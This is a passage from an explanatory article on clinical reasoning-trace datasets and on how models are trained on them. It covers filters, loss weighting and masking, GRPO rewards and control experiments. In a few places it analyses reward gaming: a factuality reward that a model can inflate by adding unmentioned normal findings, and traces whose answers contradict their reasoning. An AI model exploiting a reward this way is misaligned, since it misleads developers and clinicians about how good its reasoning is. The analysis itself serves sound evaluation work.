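| Stage | Condition for keeping the trace | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
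| Extract the symptoms from the admission note | Scores at least 0.60 against WikiDoc's list for the confirmed disease | 64.1% |
| Rank the possible diagnoses | Confirmed diagnosis comes first or second | 82.8% |
| Rank them again using laboratory results from the first 12 hours | Confirmed diagnosis comes first | 68.6% |
| Predict the hospital's discharge codes | Predicted codes largely match the recorded ones | 37.2% |

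At each stage, a model made 30 attempts and the software kept the one with the best score. If that attempt didn't pass, the model made another 30, up to 120 in total. If none passed, the dataset kept an answer for that stage without any reasoning.

The first stage uses this score:

score = (matches − contradictions + n) / 2n

Here n is the number of symptoms that WikiDoc marks as definitely present or definitely absent in the disease. Full agreement scores 1, full contradiction scores 0 and an empty answer scores 0.5. The score compares the answer with a typical case of the disease, so an accurate reading of an unusual patient can fail. If WikiDoc's row for embolism marked a productive cough as absent, a model would lose points for correctly recording the hip patient's cough.

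The later checks are good at removing traces that end far from the recorded diagnosis. Suppose a CT scan had confirmed that the hip patient had an embolism. A trace that ranked embolism third, after pneumonia and heart failure, would fail the second stage, but one that ranked it second, after pneumonia, would pass.

However, a model that reached the right diagnosis would pass the check whatever reasons it gave. It could write that a productive cough is typical of embolism, ignore the calf altogether and still pass. Repeated attempts make this worse, because each one is another chance to reach the right diagnosis by luck. The check can also reject good reasoning, since a doctor could have had sound reasons for ranking embolism third on the evidence available at the time.

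Frick and colleagues tested whether their filter selects better reasons and found no sign that it does. Two clinicians rated explanations from 42 admissions without knowing which had gone through the filter. They judged about 92% of the explanations for diagnoses valid, both with the filtering process and from the same model without it. The estimated difference was 1.2 percentage points in favour of the unfiltered explanations, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. Explanations that had passed the filter also did not clearly differ from those that had failed. With so few admissions, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Training on the filtered traces did improve the models' coding, but this could happen even if the filter did not improve the reasons.

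When an accepted answer was not perfect, the software corrected it to match the record but left the preceding reasoning unchanged. At the coding stage, this happened to more than 99% of accepted traces. Some corrections added a missing code with the stock reason "Based on the admission note code X is suspected." The reasoning in a trace can therefore end with one list of codes while the answer gives a different one. Fine-tuning on such an example trains the model to give an answer that does not follow from its reasoning.

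The filter can be no better than the reference diagnoses it checks against. A clinician who reviewed 350 cases agreed with the reference diagnosis in 77.1% of them. Frick and colleagues excluded 60.7% of the candidate admissions because the discharge diagnosis had no usable match in WikiDoc. The excluded patients more often had infections or injuries, so the traces under-represent those problems.

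### Guidelines as computer programs

A clinical guideline sets out what to do for patients who meet certain conditions. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this structure to generate traces. They selected 841 guidelines, 607 of them from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 extracted the recommendations, drew each one as a decision tree and checked the trees for gaps. A converter then turned the trees into 2,793 short programs, each of which takes a patient's details and returns the recommended action.

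For example, a program for the pulmonary embolism guideline described earlier would return "CT scan" if the estimated probability is at least 50% or D-dimer is raised, and "no scan" otherwise. This program is an illustration and is not taken from the dataset.

To make an ordinary question, the software picks a set of values, such as a probability of 30% and a raised D-dimer, and runs the program with them, which returns "CT scan". GPT-5.4 then writes out the program's steps in words: the probability is below 50%, so the decision depends on D-dimer, and because D-dimer is raised, the patient needs a scan.

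Shen and colleagues also made questions about altered patients. These hide one detail and change another. A question might give a probability of 30%, state that the patient did not need a scan, and ask what would happen if the probability were 60%. The trace has three steps:

1. Infer the hidden detail. Without a recommendation to scan, D-dimer cannot have been raised.
2. Make the change, from 30% to 60%, and keep everything else the same.
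3. Follow the rule again. The patient now needs a scan.

The dataset has 4,963 ordinary questions and 5,028 about altered patients. Shen and colleagues kept an alteration only if it changed the program's output, so the training material shows how the recommendation in each pair depends on a finding that the developers control. A case report doesn't offer this comparison because it describes the patient only as they were.

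Neither kind of question is based on a real patient. The software chooses the values and presents them as already measured. In the hip patient's case, much of the difficulty lies in estimating the probability of embolism from a fever, a cough, a recent operation and a swollen calf, and a trace that begins with "probability 30%" omits that step.

The other weakness is that a guideline can be mistranslated into a program. Shen and colleagues reran all the stored questions and got the same answers every time, but this shows only that the programs are consistent, not that they match the guidelines. When the team compared one rule with its source, they found an error. The guideline called for collecting a child's urine by catheter if a reliable "clean-catch" sample was not available, but the program could recommend both methods at once. Correcting the program changed four of the six altered-patient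 questions based on that rule. The team does not estimate how many other programs contain similar mistakes.

### A fixed workflow for chest X-rays

Radiologists' reports also give a conclusion with little of the reasoning behind it. Fan, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Step-CoT*, filled that gap with seven multiple-choice questions, always in the same order:

1. Is there any abnormal density in the lungs?
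2. How is the abnormality distributed?
3. What pattern does it form?
4. Where is it?
5. Does it have clear edges or distinctive internal features?
6. Does it affect neighbouring structures?
7. What is the most likely diagnosis?

Clinical experts designed questions to follow the usual order of reading a chest X-ray. The language model DeepSeek-R1 answered them for 10,068 X-rays and wrote a short reason for each answer. One board-certified physician reviewed the procedure and the labels.

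DeepSeek-R1 worked only from the written reports, not the images. Its instructions were to state reasons directly, without phrases such as "the report describes". Where it complied, the reasons read like observations of an X-ray, although they came from a written report. If the report did not answer a question, the model was supposed to infer an answer from other labels where it could. Some of the early steps may therefore have been inferred from the diagnosis they appear to lead to.

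Two-thirds of the X-rays are normal. In the normal case that Fan and colleagues print in full, the model outputs "no abnormality" for the first question, "N/A" for the next five and "normal" for the last. If the other normal cases follow this pattern, most of the traces contain very little reasoning.

The fixed order makes traces easy to compare but limits what they can contain. For the hip patient, the seven steps would record an increased density, its pattern and its position, and probably end in "pneumonia". None of the questions is about her operation or her calf, and the nine possible answers to the last question don't include pulmonary embolism. The workflow covers describing a chest X-ray, which is only part of diagnosing this patient.

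### Synthetic traces in a clinical format

A developer can also use a language model to invent both the patient and the reasoning, without any source text. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) used Google's Gemma 3 27B to write 107,033 such examples for training a medical model.

Each diagnostic trace had to go from symptoms to physical findings, then test results, then a narrower list of possible diseases. Traces for planning treatment, estimating a patient's outlook and making decisions with incomplete information had to follow different sequences. Every trace needed at least eight steps of no more than ten words each. To make the diagnostic cases harder, the instructions called for atypical symptoms in 70% of them and rare conditions in 60%.

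Adly and colleagues say the result models the step-by-step reasoning of expert clinicians. Clinicians would recognise the order of the steps, but that order came from the developers' instructions, and Gemma generated the content. The developers did not base the format of eight ten-word steps on observations of clinicians reasoning. The hip patient's trace has five steps, so a model required to produce eight would have to split some or add others.

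A footnote credits the company's chief medical officer with validating the generated responses. Reading all 107,033 at one minute each would take almost 1,800 hours, so a complete check is unlikely. A doctor's validation is valuable, but it can show only that the reasoning is acceptable, as with the drafts in Pathology-CoT. Gemma generated these traces, so a model that agreed closely with them would be matching Gemma's reasoning, not necessarily a doctor's.

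*OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) built 196,000 reasoning traces from images in biomedical papers, their captions and the passages that discuss them. It included a question only if the source text both stated the answer and explained the basis for it. One model drafted the reasoning, a second removed claims that the source did not support and put the rest into a fixed format, and a third checked the result. Unlike Gemma's, these traces rest on published evidence about real images. But the first model received the correct answer along with the image, so it had to justify a conclusion it already had.

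### Hindsight

People who write case reports are in the same position, because they know the answer before they start writing. They have little reason to describe a mistake that a later test corrected, or to say how unsure they were. The Bartholin's gland trace mentions the tumour and the cyst only to dismiss them. In another example from Wu and colleagues, a liver transplant patient developed psychosis and was finally diagnosed with schizophrenia. Each of the three extracted reasons rules out another cause, but none shows which cause had worried the doctors most, or for how long.

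Suppose again that the CT scan found a clot in the hip patient's lung. Before the scan, the step about her calf might have read:

> Pneumonia does not explain the swollen, tender calf. A clot would, but the operation alone can make a leg swell. Pneumonia is still more likely, but embolism has to be excluded.

In a case report written afterwards, it might become:

> We considered pneumonia, but it did not explain the swollen, tender calf, which pointed to a clot.

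The second version is true and easier to follow, but it leaves out the innocent explanation for the swelling and the fact that pneumonia was the leading diagnosis. If the scan had been clear, the same doctors might have written that they considered embolism but that the swelling was due to the operation. The same swollen calf would then be evidence for a clot in one report and a side effect of surgery in the other, although the doctors could not have known which was right when they saw it. A model trained on reports like these could learn to interpret ambiguous findings with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

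How Wu and colleagues select and present cases may add to the effect. They require a stated diagnosis, which removes unsolved cases, and they choose the test cases partly for how clearly their authors explain themselves. They also acknowledge that each question presents the patient at a single point in time, whereas doctors revise their list of possibilities as results arrive. In practice, a doctor would have to decide what to do about the calf before seeing the scan.

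Hindsight also affects traces that no case author wrote. In MERLIN-DDx, the models write without being told the diagnosis, but the software keeps the attempts that come closest to the correct one. Even the admission notes were reconstructed by Frick and colleagues from discharge summaries, which doctors complete at the end of a patient's stay. Some of the text may date from the patient's arrival, but doctors could have revised it once they knew the diagnosis.

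Removing the doubts has some advantages. A developer may not want a model to copy every mistaken step, and a doctor who looks back on a case may find a better reason than their first one. But these traces contain few examples of how to proceed before the answer is known. The clinicians who dictated traces for CheXthought had to list their uncertainties before they had a confirmed answer, although they could look at the original report.

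### How much of each trace a clinician wrote

The table below ranks the datasets by how much of each trace clinicians wrote. The order of the middle rows is a judgement call, because a radiologist's findings and a guideline's logic are different kinds of contribution. The ranking does not measure medical quality, since a well-made guideline can be more reliable than one doctor's dictation. The table omits ICU-REACT because the term "clinician-in-the-loop" could describe several rows.

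| Dataset | Built by | What clinicians contributed to each trace | What a model contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXthought | Sharma and colleagues | Spoke and corrected the whole trace | Transcription and some translation |
| MedCaseReasoning | Wu and colleagues | Wrote the reasons, usually after learning the answer | Selected, summarised and joined them |
| Pathology-CoT | Wang, Wu and colleagues | Chose where to look, sometimes commented aloud, and reviewed the drafts | Wrote most of the reasons |
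| Step-CoT | Fan and colleagues | Reported the findings and designed the seven questions | Answered the questions and wrote the reasons |
| OpenMedReason (196,000 traces from papers) | Baghbanzadeh and colleagues | Published the evidence, where the papers' authors were clinicians | Wrote the trace with the answer in hand |
| MedGuideX | Shen and colleagues | Wrote the guideline, but considered no particular patient | Extracted the rule and wrote the trace |
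| MERLIN-DDx | Frick and colleagues | Recorded the patient's findings and diagnosis | Wrote all the reasoning |
| Gazal-R1's synthetic examples | Adly and colleagues | Validated responses after a model had written them | Invented the patient and wrote all the reasoning |

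## Training a model on the traces

A developer has to decide what the model should learn from the traces. It could learn to reproduce the text, or learn only one part of a trace, such as where a pathologist looked. It could instead write its own steps and receive a score for them. The choice matters because a model can learn the wording of clinical reasoning without the judgement behind it.

### The fine-tuning loss

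Supervised fine-tuning works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the example output. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, used the standard version to train a vision-language model on chest X-rays. In simplified notation, it is:

loss = − Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

- x is the case, including any images and the question.
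- y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the example output: first the trace, then the diagnosis. T is the total number of tokens.
- p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position t, given the case and all the preceding tokens.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, which training adjusts to make the sum smaller.

A token adds nothing to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 100%, 0.69 when the probability is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%.

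The median trace in CheXthought has 117 words, or about 156 tokens at the usual rate of four tokens to three English words. If a four-token diagnosis follows, it supplies four of the 160 terms in the loss, or 2.5%. Its share of the total loss also depends on how hard the tokens are to predict. If the model gives each trace token a probability of 90% and each diagnosis token 50%, the diagnosis accounts for about 14% of the loss and the trace for the other 86%.

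Much of that pressure concerns wording, because the loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives the exact token in the example. Suppose the trace describes the hip patient's calf as "swollen", and the model gives that token a probability of 60%. The loss for that token is 0.51 whether the other 40% goes to "enlarged", which means nearly the same, or to "normal", which reverses the finding. No term in the loss measures whether a step follows from the one before.

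Imitation can still teach a model something about medicine, because it has to use the case to predict "swollen" for some patients and "normal" for others. But many tokens don't require this kind of judgement. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that, in traces by two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, the tokens hardest for models to predict were mostly those that change the direction of the argument. Even after training, their average loss was 1.5 to 1.8, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 17% to 22%. Routine tokens, such as those in simple sums, had a low loss. In the hip patient's trace, the hard part would probably be the start of step 4, where the evidence begins to count against pneumonia as a full explanation. A model could predict most of the other tokens well and still fail to predict that change.

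An experiment on arithmetic shows that a model can learn to reproduce the visible part of another system's work without acquiring the computation that made it useful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can do better on some problems if it first writes filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-235B, on Opus's filler. Qwen learned to write the filler, but writing it did not make Qwen more accurate. This is an extreme case, because filler, unlike a clinical trace, contains no information about the problem.

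Training is also easier than real use, because the model always predicts each token from the preceding tokens in the example. When it diagnoses a real patient, it has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything it trained on.

Plain fine-tuning is a sensible choice when a developer has many good traces and wants the model to adopt their format. It is also a common first stage before reinforcement learning. Its typical failure is that the model copies the style of the traces without the reasoning, which is hard to notice because the output reads like a clinician's.

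### Weighting and masking

A developer can change what the model learns by giving each token a weight, w:

loss = − Σ wₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Σ wₜ

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary loss averaged over the tokens. Setting a token's weight to 0 masks it, so the model still uses the token as context but is not trained to produce it.

*Balanced Thinking* (2026) weights the loss to counter verbosity. It argues that the unweighted loss can lead a vision-language model to write long, fluent reasoning without getting the answer right. It calculates separate losses for the reasoning and the answer, so that neither counts more for being longer, and gradually changes their relative weight during training. If the two parts counted equally in the 160-token example, the diagnosis would supply half the total weight instead of 2.5%, and each of its tokens would count 39 times as much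 as a trace token. The method also treats the marker that ends the reasoning as part of the answer, which gives the model more training in when to stop.

Giving the diagnosis more weight in training is useful when traces are much longer than answers. Too much weight defeats the purpose of having traces, because if only the diagnosis counts, the model can improve its answers without getting better at writing the steps.

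Masking is useful when a trace contains text the model should read but not learn to write. For example, the hip patient's doctor might have first written "pneumonia explains everything", then corrected this after examining her legs. Deleting the mistake would make the trace read like a case report written in hindsight, while ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to make the mistake. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks an incorrect first answer and trains only on the criticism and revision that follow, so that the model learns to correct the error without learning to make it.

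Traces can also be used to train a model's decisions without training its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this for models that decide whether to intervene. It took reasoning the model had written before any fine-tuning, kept only the examples that led to the correct decision, and masked everything except the decision. It discarded the rest instead of rewriting them, because an explanation written to fit a known answer would be a justification after the fact. This avoids teaching the model someone else's style, but the model also learns no new steps from clinicians.

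### Separating reasoning from knowledge

In *DxDirector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used masking to train two abilities separately. Their 7-billion-parameter model starts with only a patient's vague complaint and has to work out what other information it needs. At each step, it writes out its reasoning and then a question. It answers the question itself if general medical knowledge is enough, and passes it to a physician if the answer requires an examination or a test.

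Training alternates between batches that teach reasoning and batches that teach knowledge. For the hip patient, one step and the final summary might look like this:

| Part | Illustrative text | Reasoning batch | Knowledge batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Recent surgery makes a clot possible, so her legs matter. | Trained | Masked |
| Question | Is either calf swollen or tender? | Trained | Masked |
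| Answer | One calf is swollen and tender. | Masked | Trained |
| Final summary | Pneumonia is more likely, but embolism must be excluded. | Masked | Trained |

Unlike the reasoning batches, the knowledge batches also include the patient's clinical details in the input, in place of a physician's replies. The model therefore learns to ask about the calf without learning to guess what the physician will find. Under an ordinary loss, it would have to predict "swollen and tender" from little more than a complaint of breathlessness, which would train it to invent findings.

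The two kinds of batch provide separate training signals, but both adjust the same parameters, so they do not create two separate abilities inside the model. The thinking is also synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the steps with access to the patient's full details, and another OpenAI model, o1-preview, then wrote the thinking for each step. Xu and colleagues generated the thinking separately because it otherwise revealed findings that the model should not yet have had. Medical experts reviewed samples.

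A further stage teaches the model to choose better questions. At each step, the model writes three alternatives, and each receives a reward based on how the case turns out:

reward = 10 / number of requests to the physician, if the final answer is correct; otherwise 0

A correct diagnosis scores 5 after two requests and 2 after five. Training then makes the thinking behind the higher-scoring alternative more likely relative to the thinking behind the lower-scoring one.

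Xu and colleagues designed this reward to save physicians' time, but it could encourage premature closure. If the hip patient turned out to have only pneumonia, a model that never asked about her legs would receive a higher reward than one that asked and then requested a CT scan, even though the second model managed the risk properly. The reward counts requests regardless of how dangerous the unexamined alternative diagnosis was. Their system has a separate monitor that hands high-risk cases to a physician, which may catch some of these patients.

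This design is most useful when a model has to gather information over several steps and each trace includes text from another person. There is less reason to separate the two abilities when the model gets the whole case at the start, as in most exam questions.

### Rewarding correct observations

In reinforcement learning, the model does not have to match an example word for word. It writes its own output, receives a score and becomes more likely to write outputs that score well. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps.

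ChestX-Reasoner takes its reasoning steps from radiologists' reports. For each question, GPT-4o plans which findings to check, looks up each one in the report and joins the results into a chain of reasoning. If the report does not mention a finding, GPT-4o records it as normal, on the assumption that radiologists rarely leave out abnormalities. Fan, Liang and colleagues used this method to produce 59,000 training examples with reasoning. They had another 1.2 million with answers only.

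They removed any chain containing an observation that the report did not support, but this does not ensure that the answer follows from the steps. In one example they print, the steps describe a normal heart, a normal mediastinum (the central part of the chest), no significant opacity in the lungs and a correctly placed catheter, with oedema (fluid in the lungs) unlikely. Yet the final answer is the option that lists an enlarged mediastinum, an enlarged heart, opacity, oedema and a device. The steps contradict four of those five findings, which is much the same fault as in MERLIN-DDx's corrected traces.

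The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of example. In the reinforcement learning stage, software extracts the clinical observations from each output and compares them with the report:

factuality = observations that count as correct / all observations in the output

Suppose the hip patient's report mentions consolidation and a normal heart, and the model writes four observations:

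- "Consolidation" is in the report, so it counts as correct.
- "Normal heart size" is also in the report and counts as correct.
- "No rib fracture" is not in the report but counts as correct because it describes something normal.
- "Fluid around the lung" is not in the report and counts as wrong.

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. The model also receives 1 point for using the required format and up to 1 point for the answer. For examples with no report, the model receives only the format and answer points.

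The rule about normal findings lets a model raise its score by writing more, because the formula does not penalize length or irrelevance. If the model added another six statements such as "no collapsed lung", and the report mentioned none of those findings, its score would rise to 9/10 even though it had not become better at detecting findings. Developers could check for this by counting the normal findings in each output before and after training.

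The reward can also discourage reasoning that goes beyond the image. If the report does not mention the hip operation or the calf, discussing them does not raise the model's score, and the software might count them as unsupported observations. The model could then lose points for the steps that led it to consider embolism.

### Comparing outputs within a group

A reward of 2.5 means little until one knows how hard the case is. Fan, Liang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model answer the same case several times and compares the results. Each output receives an advantage:

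advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

ChestX-Reasoner uses eight outputs per case, but four are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that all four use the correct format:

| Output | Format | Diagnosis | Factuality | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +1.26 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.63 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.63 |
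| D | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.26 |

The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.79, so A's advantage is (3.0 − 2.0) / 0.79, or 1.26. Training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, weighting A and D most heavily. Two further terms limit how much the model can change in one update and how far it can drift from its earlier behaviour. If all four outputs had earned the same reward, every difference from the mean would be zero and the comparison would provide no training signal.

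Without the factuality score, the rewards would be 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training would not favor A over B, although half of B's observations are wrong. The factuality score corrects this, but an output with the right diagnosis and entirely false observations still earns 2 points, the same as one with the wrong diagnosis and entirely true observations.

ChestX-Reasoner's formula adds the scores together before calculating the advantage, so every token in an output gets the same advantage. Despite its name, the "process reward" therefore doesn't show the model which steps were good. Output B has a positive advantage, so training makes its false observations more likely along with its true ones. The model can learn to drop the false ones only through comparison with outputs like A, over many cases.

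Fan, Liang and colleagues found that adding the process reward, which they call essential, raised their overall score for reasoning quality only slightly, from 0.512 to 0.525. That score includes the same factuality measure that the model had trained on. Each step of reinforcement learning also took about 15 times as long as a step of fine-tuning on the same eight processors.

A process reward makes sense when each case has an independent record of what the model should have observed, and when the model can already produce some good outputs. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the general-purpose model, with rewards only for the format and the answer, gave poor and unstable results.

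### Rewarding only the label and the format

*Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same group comparison but did not score the reasoning. Its models read the text of a radiology report and list which of 13 findings it mentions, with a reason for each. This is simpler than diagnosis because the report's author has already interpreted the image.

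The reward is:

reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

Accuracy is the average of precision (the share of listed findings that are correct) and recall (the share of correct findings that the model lists). If a report mentions consolidation and pneumonia and the model lists only consolidation, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its accuracy is 0.75 and its total reward is 0.80. The format score is zero if the reasoning section is empty or only repeats the list of findings.

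Beyond that minimum, the content of the reasoning has no effect on the reward. The model could justify "consolidation" by citing a rib fracture and still earn 0.80. This training can improve the model's reasons if better reasons help it reach the right label, but it doesn't directly reward true reasons.

Even so, the reasoning improved, apparently because the first stage of training had damaged it. Wei and colleagues first fine-tuned three small language models on 2,000 reports with labels but no reasons. One of them, LLaMA, then stopped explaining its answers and only listed diseases. The second stage, reinforcement learning, partly restored its explanations. Two radiologists compared outputs from before and after this stage for 50 reports. One preferred the later reasoning in 30 cases and the earlier in 17, the other preferred the later in 18 and the earlier in 11, and they had no preference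 in the rest. The result shows recovery from label-only training, which is easier than learning to reason like a clinician.

Wei and colleagues attribute LLaMA's loss of reasoning to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites an existing ability. A more specific explanation is that they deliberately left the reasoning section of each training example empty, so the training loss directly rewarded the model for writing nothing there. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) addresses this problem by masking the empty section, which lets the model learn the answer without learning to skip the reasoning. The empty sections cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two models were trained on them too and did not lose their reasoning completely.

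Forgetting can also affect abilities unrelated to the traces. Wei and colleagues found that MedAlpaca, which its developers had fine-tuned to answer medical questions, initially did much worse than general-purpose models because it followed instructions poorly. Its specialised training may have contributed to this, although its underlying model is also older. One precaution is replay, which means mixing general material into the specialised training. Xu and colleagues added 500,000 general texts to about 21 million medical ones when they first trained their model on medicine.

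A developer who has diagnoses but no traces will naturally reward only the label and the format, but even a few traces may be worth collecting. When Wei and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on 200 reports that included reasons written by GPT-4o, the models' reasoning was stronger, but their classifications were generally somewhat less accurate.

### Learning the answers to fixed steps

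A model can also learn clinical steps without writing any reasoning. Step-CoT pairs every chest X-ray with the same seven questions, and Fan, Ou and colleagues trained two models to choose an answer to each. The dataset also includes reasons written by DeepSeek-R1, but neither model learns to reproduce them.

The larger model, called the teacher, receives the image and the text of the questions. It represents the seven questions as points in a network, with an eighth point as a shared memory. After answering a question, it stores a summary of its prediction in the memory, which it can use when answering later questions. An answer about the location of an abnormality can therefore influence the diagnosis.

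The smaller model, the student, sees only the image. It learns from three signals at each step:

- The correct answer.
- The probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible answers. If the teacher gives pneumonia 60% and collapsed lung tissue 30%, the student learns that the second was a serious alternative, which the correct answer alone would not show.
- The teacher's view of which cases resemble one another.

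The student has about half as many parameters as the teacher and runs 15 times as fast. This approach suits a hospital that wants quick, comparable answers to a fixed set of questions, but not cases like the hip patient's, where an important step is not on the list.

The main danger of training on the traces is that the model will memorise a template. The many normal cases probably share one nearly empty sequence of answers. Fan, Ou and colleagues report that a few sequences account for much of the dataset, and interpret this as a sign of consistent clinical reasoning. Such repetition also makes it easy for a model to do well by learning the most common sequence.

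Some of their results look like this failure. A model that always answered "normal" would be right in 67.1% of the test cases, but its average sensitivity would be only 11.1%, because it would detect every normal case and none of the eight abnormal diagnoses. CLIP, an existing image-and-text model that they trained on Step-CoT, had an accuracy of 69.2% and a sensitivity of 12.0%. If they averaged sensitivity in the same way, CLIP had learned little more than to answer "normal". The teacher did much better, with an accuracy of 78.3% and a sensitivity of 46.0%, so a better design can reduce the risk that the dataset's template creates.

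### Learning where to look

Pathology-CoT contains both the regions that pathologists examined and written reasons for examining them. The diagnostic system that Wang, Wu and colleagues built from it, Pathology-o3, learns only the regions. It works in three stages:

1. A vision-language model looks at a small image of the whole slide and forms a first impression.
2. An object detector called YOLOv8, trained on the recorded viewing behaviour, draws boxes around the regions that a pathologist would be likely to examine.
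3. The vision-language model receives a magnified image of each region, describes what it shows and combines the descriptions into a diagnosis.

The vision-language model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team used without further training. The reasons in its output therefore come from its original training and the instructions it received. Pathologists reviewed the reasons in the dataset, but the detector learns only to draw boxes, so Pathology-o3 learns where pathologists look but not why.

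Leaving the reasons out of the detector's training is reasonable, since a model had drafted most of them anyway. It also lets developers replace Gemini when a better model appears. The detector is small enough to run on an ordinary hospital computer, and it seems to have learned the locations well. Its boxes improved cancer detection almost as much as a senior pathologist's boxes did.

But the viewing logs used to train the detector do not record why a pathologist paused. If pathologists often stopped at a harmless feature that was common on these slides, the detector would learn to select it too.

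The detector also proposes its regions before Gemini has examined any of them closely, so a finding in the first region cannot change where the system looks next. A pathologist who sees something suspicious can go back and search for more of it. For the hip patient, the system's approach would be like examining a fixed list of body parts, based on what doctors usually check in breathless patients. The list might well include her calves, but it would be the same whether or not she had just had an operation.

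## Measuring what the traces add to diagnostic accuracy

A model usually diagnoses better after training on traces than before, but this doesn't show that the traces helped. The training also gives it practice in the test's format and thousands of new cases with their diagnoses. To isolate the effect of the traces, a developer has to give several copies of one model the same cases and the same amount of training, and vary only what each copy learns to write.

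### The controls and what each rules out

Suppose a developer trains a model on clinicians' traces for 10,000 patients like the one with the new hip, and its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%. If one of the control copies below also reached 60%, the explanation listed beside it would be enough to account for the rise.

| Control | What the copy learns to write | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | The diagnosis | The cases and their diagnoses were enough |
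| Report-only | The radiologist's ordinary report | Any expert text about the patient would have helped as much |
| Synthetic traces | Steps written by a language model about the same patients | Step-by-step text helps whoever writes it |
| Shuffled traces | Steps taken from a different patient with the same diagnosis | The length, vocabulary and format of the traces help, even if the steps don't fit the patient |

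A shuffled trace for the hip patient might mention a long flight and chest pain before reaching her diagnosis. If a copy trained on shuffled traces diagnosed as accurately as one trained on matching traces, then matching the steps to each patient's findings would have added nothing to accuracy.

Shuffling the traces also keeps the training budgets equal. If a trace is 156 tokens long and a diagnosis is four, a copy that learns both trains on 40 times as many output tokens per case as a label-only copy. The label-only copy could match that total by making 40 passes for each pass the other copy makes, but it would probably memorise the cases. A copy trained on shuffled traces can match both the tokens and the passes, because shuffled traces are as long as real ones.

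In CheXthought, Sharma and colleagues took abnormal X-rays on which a model had missed every finding and asked it again, adding a text description of how an expert searches an image. When the description gave a narrow search path, Google's MedGemma 1.5 recovered 76% of the cases and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open vision-language model, recovered 70%. When it gave randomly placed points instead, they recovered 41% and 12%. More than half of MedGemma's apparent benefit therefore didn't require an expert's path. Some improvement was likely on any second attempt because the team had picked cases that the model got wrong the first time.

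That experiment changed the prompt and involved no training. None of the training comparisons below includes shuffled traces.

### Human traces, reports and synthetic traces for chest X-rays

CheXthought comes closest to the ideal comparison between kinds of text. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-VL on the same images, with the same learning rate and three passes through the data. They trained one copy on the clinicians' traces with cursor coordinates, one on the traces alone, one on the original radiology reports, and one on synthetic traces written by OpenAI's GPT 5.2. They then tested all four and the untrained base model on 600 X-rays from outside the training data. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 300 of these, and the other 300 came from MIMIC-CXR, a companion to the MIMIC-IV hospital records. Each set was split evenly between normal and abnormal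 images.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with F1 in the last column:

| Training | All images | NIH | MIMIC | Normal | Abnormal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human traces and coordinates | 62.7 | 66.3 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 54.3 | 59.3 |
| Human traces | 52.3 | 64.3 | 40.3 | 55.7 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| Reports | 50.5 | 57.7 | 43.3 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| None (base model) | 40.3 | 51.0 | 29.7 | 76.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
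| Synthetic traces | 25.0 | 28.3 | 21.7 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 18.5 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × correct findings / (2 × correct findings + false findings + missed findings)

Correctly calling an image normal does not raise F1, so a program that answered "normal" every time would have an accuracy of 50% on this test but an F1 of zero. The base model behaved somewhat like that program. It recognised only 4.3% of the abnormal images, and its F1 of 6.8% means that it almost never named the right finding. Any training that got it to name findings would have produced a large improvement, so comparing a trained model with the base model is a poor way to measure the value of clinicians' reasoning.

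Reports are a better baseline, and the human traces alone beat them by only 1.8 percentage points. That is about 11 images out of 600, and each score has a margin of error of roughly four points. The traces did better on the NIH images (64.3% against 57.7%) but worse on the MIMIC images (40.3% against 43.3%). They also did slightly worse on F1 and on abnormal images, so their small overall lead came from fewer false alarms. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the traces improve classification relative to reports, but these figures are too close to support that.

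Adding the coordinates clearly improved accuracy, by 10.4 points, or about 62 images. Around 50 of those were normal MIMIC images that the copy without coordinates had called abnormal. On abnormal images across both sources, the gain was only 5.3 points. The coordinates therefore seem to have reduced false alarms at one hospital more than they helped the model find disease. Training a copy with scrambled coordinates would show whether it matters where they point.

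Even the best copy did not clearly beat MedGemma 1.5, a ready-made model with no training on CheXthought. MedGemma scored 58.5%, and the difference of 4.2 points was not statistically significant. Because MedGemma is a different model with different training, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the traces. But it matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for thousands of hours of dictation.

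### Why synthetic traces did worse than no training

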